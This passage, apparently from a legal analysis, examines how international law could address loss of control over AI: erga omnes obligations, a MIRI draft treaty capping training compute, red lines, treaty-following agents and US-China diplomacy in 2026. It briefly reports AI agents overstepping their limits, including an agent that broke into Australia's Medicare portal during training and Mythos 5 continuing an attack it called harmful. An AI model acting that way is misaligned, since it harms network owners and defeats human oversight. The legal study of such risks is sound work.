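Four years later, the ICJ took a different approach in *Barcelona Traction* (1970). Belgium had sued Spain on behalf of Belgian shareholders in a bankrupt electricity company. It lost because the company was Canadian, so the right to complain belonged to Canada. The ICJ contrasted this ordinary rule with obligations towards the international community as a whole, in which all states have a legal interest because the rights involved are so important. Its examples were the bans on aggression, genocide,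 slavery and racial discrimination. This passage did not affect the outcome, and *Identification and legal consequences of obligations erga omnes in international law* (Asada, 2025) notes the view that the passage did not specifically address the right to sue.

*Belgium v. Senegal* (2012) established such a right under a treaty. Hissène Habré, the former president of Chad, was living in Senegal, accused of mass torture. Belgium complained that Senegal had breached the Convention against Torture by neither prosecuting nor extraditing him. The ICJ held that every party to the convention has an interest in the others' compliance, so Belgium did not need a special interest of its own. Lawyers call duties owed to all the parties to a treaty *erga omnes partes*. The Court ordered Senegal to prosecute Habré without further delay if it did not extradite him, and in 2016 a special court in Dakar convicted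 him.

The Gambia, a West African state, accused Myanmar of genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, in *The Gambia v. Myanmar*. Most of the refugees had fled to Bangladesh, which could not sue because of its reservation to the Genocide Convention. Myanmar argued that The Gambia could not sue either. In July 2022 the ICJ rejected this argument and let the case proceed. Judge Xue Hanqin dissented, as she had in the Belgian case, because she thought a shared interest in compliance does not give a state the right to sue.

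Asada mentions *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014) as another possible example. It is probably the closest to an AI case, because no person or state had suffered a particular injury. Australia complained that Japan's scientific whaling programme broke the whaling convention, and the ICJ ordered Japan to revoke the permits. But a right to complain under a treaty lasts only while the other state remains a party, and in 2019 Japan left the convention and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

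### The climate opinion on duties to all states

The ICJ applied both ideas to climate change in its 2025 opinion. According to *Defining state obligations in a warming world*, a summary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the Court found that states owe the whole international community a customary duty to prevent significant harm to the climate system, because all states have an interest in global commons such as the atmosphere and the high seas. It also found that states owe their duties under the climate treaties to all the other parties, citing the treaties' recognition of climate change as a common concern.

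*The ICJ gives common concern principle legal teeth*, a commentary on the environmental site Earth.Org, contends that the phrase was only a "political premise" before the opinion and that the Court gave it new significance. The Court did give the phrase more weight than the Commission had in 2021, but it did not derive any new duty from it. It used the phrase to decide to whom states owe their existing treaty duties.

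According to Mondaq's *ICJ issues landmark opinion on climate change*, a state that has suffered no injury may demand that the wrongdoer end a breach and guarantee not to repeat it, but may not claim reparation for itself. Article 48 of the Articles on State Responsibility lists the same remedies. It also lets such a state claim reparation for the injured state or for others whom the obligation protects, although the International Law Commission described this right as a development of the law.

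### A complaint before there is a victim

Obligations erga omnes are the best answer to the claim that loss of control has no identifiable victim. If a host state owed all others a duty to assess dangerous training runs, and it let a company begin one without an assessment, New Zealand could demand the assessment without showing that its people were in more danger than anyone else. Cessation is also the most useful remedy against a permanent loss of control, because a court could order the state to end its breach before control was lost. But the duty would have to require the assessment itself, not only the prevention of harm.

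It is harder to show that a host state owes such a duty to all states. If the United States owed a duty over the Medicare breach, it owed that duty to Australia, whose server the agent had entered. Canada likewise owed its duty over the Trail smelter's fumes to the United States, so a third state such as France could not have complained. The ICJ treated the customary climate duty as owed to all states because the atmosphere is a commons. Computer networks are not a commons in this sense, since every server has an owner and is on some state's territory or under its control.

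A claimant could reply that the common interest matters more than the physical commons, and that in *Barcelona Traction* the International Court of Justice based duties owed to all states on the importance of the rights at stake. The ban on genocide, for example, protects no shared resource. This argument is persuasive for a system that threatens all of humanity, which is the kind of event with the least evidence, but not for an agent that copies statistics.

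Writers on AI have made little use of either idea. Druzin and colleagues base their argument about extinction on precaution and the right to life, but the argument lacks a claimant, and obligations erga omnes could help supply one. In *Barcelona Traction* the ICJ included basic human rights among the sources of these obligations, and the Human Rights Committee holds that every party to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights has a legal interest in the others' compliance. Another government could therefore complain that the United States was failing to protect *Americans* from a dangerous AI system. That would avoid the dispute over whether the Covenant protects people abroad, and precautions that kept Americans safe from extinction would protect everyone else too.

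The United States has accepted, under Article 41 of the Covenant, that other states may complain about it to the Human Rights Committee if they have accepted the same procedure. Asada observes that the UN's human rights procedures do not exclude complaints by states that have suffered no injury, but none has ever made one. The Committee can only help the two sides towards a settlement and report on the facts, and the complaining state would still need evidence of a foreseeable threat to life. A complaint would nevertheless let a state formally question the United States without first finding a victim.

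### How far the climate comparison goes

Climate change is the closest precedent for treating loss of control over AI as a common concern of humankind. In both cases, private companies cause much of the danger, the danger crosses borders, and nobody can list the future victims. But almost every state has joined a climate treaty, while no comparable treaty deals with loss of control.

Duties concerning AI could exist without a treaty, since the ICJ based climate duties on customary law as well as treaties. But the Court could draw on decades of environmental judgments, treaties and declarations to establish that custom. AI has only a few years of mostly voluntary commitments, and lawyers still disagree about whether the existing duty to prevent cross-border harm covers software.

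Scientific agreement is a bigger difference between climate change and AI. In 1988 the General Assembly could recognise climate change as a common concern on emerging evidence because this imposed no obligations. The ICJ recognised obligations erga omnes 37 years later, with the IPCC's reports before it. Experts still disagree about whether an AI system could permanently escape human control. States could call AI safety a common concern despite that uncertainty, but it would be much harder to persuade a court that they already owe one another a specific duty to prevent this.

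Even if states had such a duty, compliance would be hard to monitor. Other governments can measure emissions and see whaling ships, but they may know nothing about a training run until the developer discloses it. A post on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law site, argues that AI governance is "fundamentally" a problem of institutions and calls for a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Inspectors from such a body could discover breaches that other states would otherwise not know to complain about.

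### No court without consent

An obligation erga omnes does not give any court jurisdiction. In *East Timor* (1995), Portugal sued Australia over a treaty with Indonesia on the seabed off East Timor, which Indonesia had occupied. The ICJ agreed that every state must respect a people's right to self-determination, but it refused to decide the case because it would first have had to judge the conduct of Indonesia, which had not consented to its jurisdiction. In 2006 the court dismissed a case by the Democratic Republic of the Congo against Rwanda for lack of jurisdiction, though the complaint alleged genocide.

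The ICJ could hear the cases brought by Belgium and The Gambia because the torture and genocide conventions contain clauses that refer disputes to it. A state worried about American AI developers has no such clause, and the United States no longer accepts the Court's jurisdiction generally. Both cases also concerned duties under a treaty. Asada considers the right to sue established "at least" for those duties, which leaves open whether a state could sue on the basis of custom alone.

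Outside court, an uninjured state can protest and demand that the breach stop. Whether it can also take countermeasures is disputed. Article 54 of the Articles on State Responsibility allows it to take "lawful measures" without saying whether these include countermeasures. In 2001 the International Law Commission found no clearly recognised right to take them, and Asada still calls the question extremely contentious.

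A future AI treaty could avoid some of this uncertainty. Under Article 42, if a breach radically changes the position of all the other parties, each of them counts as an injured state. Disarmament is the usual example, because each state gives up weapons on the understanding that the others will too. An agreement to limit AI training might work the same way. If one party secretly broke the limit, every other party could invoke the violator's responsibility as an injured state and, subject to the usual conditions, take countermeasures.

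### The Commission takes up the subject

The International Law Commission (2026) added obligations erga omnes to its programme of work on 30 July and appointed Masahiko Asada as special rapporteur. His 2025 proposal focuses on how to identify these obligations and the consequences of breaching them. He prefers criteria to a list, since an incomplete list might suggest that no other obligations qualify. Criteria could help a claimant in an AI case, because existing lists of these obligations do not include a duty to keep AI systems under control.

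Asada also wants to clarify whether other states may still complain after the injured state has waived its claim or obtained a remedy. That could matter if a host state quietly compensated the one country an AI agent had damaged but left the laboratory unsupervised. He would exclude countermeasures from the topic because the question has become so political, though a state without access to a court would want them as its main means of pressure.

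An early answer is unlikely. The Commission next meets in April 2027, and the UN elects the Commission's members later that year, so Asada will need a new term to continue. The atmosphere guidelines took eight years, and a project of the same length would finish in 2034. Until then, states will have to argue from the existing cases about whether any duty concerning AI is owed to everyone.

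## A draft treaty on superintelligence: what a new legal category would contain

States can write a duty to control AI into a treaty without waiting for courts or the International Law Commission to decide whether custom already imposes one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, offers a full draft with commentary. Superintelligence means AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft starts from the view that building such a system with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. An earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), drew on the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties to propose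 a worldwide limit on AI training.

### What the draft forbids

Under Article I, the parties must not develop or deploy superintelligence, and each must "prohibit and prevent" its development within its jurisdiction, as *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) quotes a near-identical version. They also must not permit activities that materially advance towards it. Article II defines superintelligence as AI so capable that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test whether a system met that definition, so the detailed rules depend on something inspectors can count, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model:

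| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | Free |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | The state reports it beforehand, and inspectors must approve it |
| More than 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty, with more than 10²³ operations | Prohibited |

By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations. Under the draft treaty, companies could keep running those models but could not train another on the same scale. The draft allows exceptions for activities such as safety tests, medical technology and self-driving cars.

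To enforce the limits, parties must find the chips. Each would have 120 days to place every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a declared facility open to inspection. Sixteen such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Used efficiently, they perform roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would need a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with an undeclared cluster of that size could therefore train a small model, but training a prohibited one would be impractical.

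The draft also restricts research, because better methods let developers achieve the same result with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 81 in four years, and a training run of 10²² operations could then achieve what had taken almost 10²⁴ at the start. Parties would have to stop research on making general-purpose training much more efficient and on more efficient AI chips. They could not fund, teach or publish prohibited work. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would still be allowed.

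A ban on publishing research restricts freedom of expression, which the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects. The Covenant allows restrictions that are necessary for national security, but a government would have to justify each one. The United States has restricted information about nuclear weapons since 1946, even when private citizens produce it. In 1979 the government went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing what the magazine called the secret of the hydrogen bomb. The government then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether this restriction is constitutional.

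### How the draft reaches private developers

Only states would be parties to the treaty, so companies such as OpenAI would have no direct duties under it. Each state would have to stop "any entity within its jurisdiction" from exceeding the treaty's limits, and would need an agency with the power to punish researchers who break the rules. The Chemical Weapons Convention works the same way. After ratifying it, the United States passed a law in 1998 to bind its own companies.

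The draft goes further than the chemical convention by requiring foreign officials to approve some training runs. For a run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, inspectors would have to see the training code and data in advance, and both American and Chinese inspectors would have to be present and approve the run in writing. A company in California would thus need a Chinese official's permission to train a medium-sized model, as a company in Shanghai would need an American's. This might reassure each government about the other, but it would be very hard to win political approval for it in either country.

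The draft deals well with companies that divide their work between countries. If a company in one state hires an engineer in a second to operate chips in a third, each state must stop the part of the work within its own jurisdiction, and none could excuse inaction by saying that another was better placed to act.

### What counts as a breach

A state would breach the treaty by exceeding a limit itself or by letting a company do so. Article II presumes that anyone who trains beyond the limits without authorisation is trying to create superintelligence, whatever they want the model for, so the treaty avoids the purpose test that makes weapons law unsuitable. A state could complain without showing that anyone was harmed, because the training run itself is the breach. The treaty would use trade only to put pressure on states outside it. Parties would normally refuse to sell them AI chips, and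 those states could challenge the refusal at the WTO, where the parties would have to rely on an exception such as the one for security.

A state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event occurs. The draft also partly solves this problem by making the event an oversized training run, which other states can complain about while the system is still under control.

It is less clear whether a government would be in breach if a company had deceived it. "Prohibit and prevent" sounds like an obligation of result, but the ICJ read the duty to prevent genocide as an obligation of conduct. The draft requires a party that discovers an illegal run to report and halt it, which suggests the drafters expected some runs to escape notice. It would help if negotiators specified which kind of obligation they mean.

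The treaty would have affected the incidents of 2026 unevenly. The Medicare agent broke into the portal during training, so OpenAI would have needed approval if the run exceeded 10²² operations. The UK's AI Security Institute only ran finished models, which the draft would allow if they had been trained before it took effect. An old model that shut down a hospital would not breach the training limits. Scher and colleagues concentrate on training because it is easier to monitor than use, and because the models of August 2025 did not clearly seem able to advance superintelligence just by being run. Developers have since begun to hand AI research to agents, so the second reason should be reassessed. The drafters accept that controls on use would be more invasive.

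A party that suspected a violation could demand an explanation from the other party within five days. It could also request an inspection at 24 hours' notice. People who revealed secret training runs could claim asylum. But the United States and China would initially decide together whether anyone had broken the rules, and either could probably block a finding against itself. If that happened, other parties would have to rely on the ordinary law of state responsibility.

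Article XII is the draft's weakest clause legally. It authorises "Protective Actions" as a last resort, including cyber sabotage and military strikes on data centres, even in states that have not joined. The draft cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article applies "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack. Some governments accept self-defence against an imminent attack, but they would still need evidence of one. Parties could agree in advance to accept inspections or the seizure of chips, but a treaty cannot remove the rights of a state outside it. Under current law, bombing such a state's data centre would normally require Security Council authorisation.

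### Less demanding designs

States could begin with a *framework convention*, which sets out general duties and leaves the detailed limits to later protocols. The 1985 convention on the ozone layer limited no chemicals, but two years later its parties agreed on the first limits in the Montreal Protocol. The 1992 climate convention led to the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which set binding targets for richer countries but was never ratified by the United States. Scher and colleagues also expect several agreements rather than one, and propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

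A framework convention could establish that the duty to prevent cross-border harm covers software, which is now disputed. It could also require a host state to collect reports of intrusions and pass them on, so that a victim like Australia would not have to rely on a company's email. The Council of Europe's AI convention is too general and has too many exceptions to do either. The danger is that governments would sign the framework and never agree on the protocols.

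Another design is a set of *red lines*, or agreed prohibitions on particular uses or behaviours of AI. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025, asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. Its examples included bans on systems that copy themselves without human authorisation and on systems that nobody can immediately shut down. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that states might also limit AI agents' ability to communicate in ways humans cannot interpret, or to infiltrate important national networks.

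Red lines would cover the small incidents that the superintelligence draft misses. If a treaty had required states to keep AI agents out of one another's government networks, Australia could have relied on it after the Medicare breach without proving that unauthorised access violates sovereignty. Such a treaty would have to specify whether a single intrusion is enough to put the host state in breach, or whether the state must also have failed to take precautions.

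A prohibition on behaviour is less useful against a permanent loss of control, because the first violation might cause that loss and make enforcement impossible. Regulators could instead prohibit dangerous capabilities. Scher and colleagues would prefer that to counting the operations used in training, but nobody can confidently predict a new model's capabilities before it is trained.

*Treaty-following agents* would be designed to carry out their users' instructions unless doing so would breach a treaty that states have chosen for them. *Treaty-Following AI* presents this as a way for rivals to trust one another without intrusive monitoring, which can expose military or commercial secrets. The agents could interpret the treaty under the ordinary rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, or the parties could write special rules and set up a tribunal for disputes about its meaning.

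Existing law already obliges states to obey their treaties. The proposal would add a duty to use only agents built to comply with those treaties. A state would breach this duty by deploying an agent without that safeguard, even if the agent never did any damage. The proposal covers only agents that states deploy, so it could apply to the British institute, with an exception for tests, but not to OpenAI.

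The bigger difficulty is that a misaligned agent might understand a treaty and still ignore it. *Treaty-Following AI* is optimistic partly because agents are getting better at reasoning about law, though it concedes that technical problems remain. In the institute's later experiments, however, Mythos 5 agreed that continuing its attack would be harmful and continued anyway. The design is promising for agents that are already reliable, but it cannot be the main protection against unreliable ones.

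### Objections to a new treaty

A new treaty could take too long. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, interviewed by Goldberg in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, traces the UN's discussion of autonomous weapons to a human rights expert's report in 2013. Thirteen years later, states have only agreed to keep talking. The first treaty to reduce American and Soviet strategic nuclear weapons took nine years of intermittent negotiation.

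Scher and colleagues reply that governments might move quickly once frightened, and would then need a text ready. The conventions adopted within months of Chernobyl support this reply, but they covered only warnings and assistance, whereas this treaty would stop an industry's most valuable work. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* criticises the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book whose warning the draft starts from. The book argues much more fully that superintelligence is dangerous than that a treaty is the best remedy or that states must adopt one now.

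Others think general international law is sufficient and only needs to be enforced. It already binds every state, including those that would never sign a new treaty. They are largely right about intrusions like those of 2026. If the United States required live monitoring of experimental agents and prompt reports of any intrusion, it would do most of what a treaty could require. A new treaty might even weaken existing duties by implying that there were none before, though negotiators could prevent that with a clause preserving them.

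The same argument is much weaker for superintelligence. A government could plausibly claim that licensing and inspecting a large training run satisfies due diligence. No court could derive a limit of 10²⁴ operations from that standard, or send inspectors to enforce it. If the only safe policy is not to train such systems, states will have to agree specifically not to train them.

Critics also say that numerical thresholds go out of date. To address this, the draft lets its technical body change them immediately for 30 days, after which the change lasts only if the United States and China both agree. There is precedent in the Montreal Protocol, whose parties can tighten limits on chemicals it already covers without every state having to ratify the change. But lower thresholds would not help much if developers found methods that need few specialised chips, or made models more capable by giving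 them more computing while they run. Scher and colleagues concede that either development could undermine their approach, and say the research ban is meant to slow the first.

Finally, a treaty without the United States or China would miss most frontier development. The drafters agree, and estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. Even an agreement between the two countries would fail within perhaps a couple of years unless it extended to others.

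States without leading AI developers still have some influence. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that produce the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of those chips. Governments could also allow only AI products that meet certain standards into their markets, a possibility *Treaty-Following AI* mentions for middle powers. But the Netherlands or Taiwan would need considerable courage to use that influence against both Washington and Beijing. A treaty among smaller states could set standards for their own markets, but it could not stop a secret training run in the United States or China, the two largest AI powers.

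### Where states stood in late November 2026

When Scher and colleagues published their paper in conference proceedings in July 2026, they still conceded that there was no political will for such an agreement. The Trump administration has since become more willing to discuss risk, but not to accept international regulation. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". ("SI", for "super intelligence", is his administration's name for AI.) He took a softer line after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, saying that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not at the cost of trillions of dollars (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*).

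American and Chinese officials have discussed an emergency channel for AI since 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegation at talks in Switzerland in 2024 treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. The two countries still agreed that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

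In September the two governments issued separate statements announcing a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as calling the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council as calling it the "AI Dialogue". InfoCom noted that the White House announcement did not make clear when the channel would start, which incidents it would cover or what information would be shared. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said that the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

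The reporting threshold would matter a great deal. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that unauthorised access by an autonomous agent would be a likely trigger, while Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm. An intrusion like the Medicare breach would count under Triolo's version but probably not under Chan's. Triolo adds that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report incidents to them. Neither version would directly benefit Australia, because the channel is only between the US and China.

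According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed at Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included this, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how it would work. The Chinese account is broader and vaguer. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported that Xi wanted the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

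An unwritten agreement can bind states if they intend to be bound. In 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the ICJ's predecessor, held Norway to an oral assurance that its foreign minister had given Denmark about Greenland. Nothing published about the Shenzhen understanding shows that the states intended it to be binding. The September announcements are more definite, since both governments say they "agreed" to set up the channel, but without a joint text or operating rules they still look like political commitments. Even if binding, they would not oblige either government to supervise its developers.

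States at the UN have so far created forums to study and discuss AI. In August 2025, the General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance as a platform for governments, companies, researchers and civil society, but taking part imposes no duty to regulate. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet again on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to The Korea Times' *S. Korea's UN envoy named co-chair of global AI governance dialogue* (2026).

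The UN's scientific panel on AI published a preliminary report on 1 July. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel warned that by the time the evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act. Its co-chair Yoshua Bengio said there is currently no scientific guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, including by acting on its own. The report is not binding, but it could matter in a claim based on due diligence. The United States could not have been expected to know of the report when OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal in June, but it would not have that excuse after a later accident.

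At an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He also called for comparable assessments and for countries to share lessons from serious incidents, as WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports. A Secretary-General cannot impose duties on states, and the principles-based framework Guterres asked for need not be a treaty.
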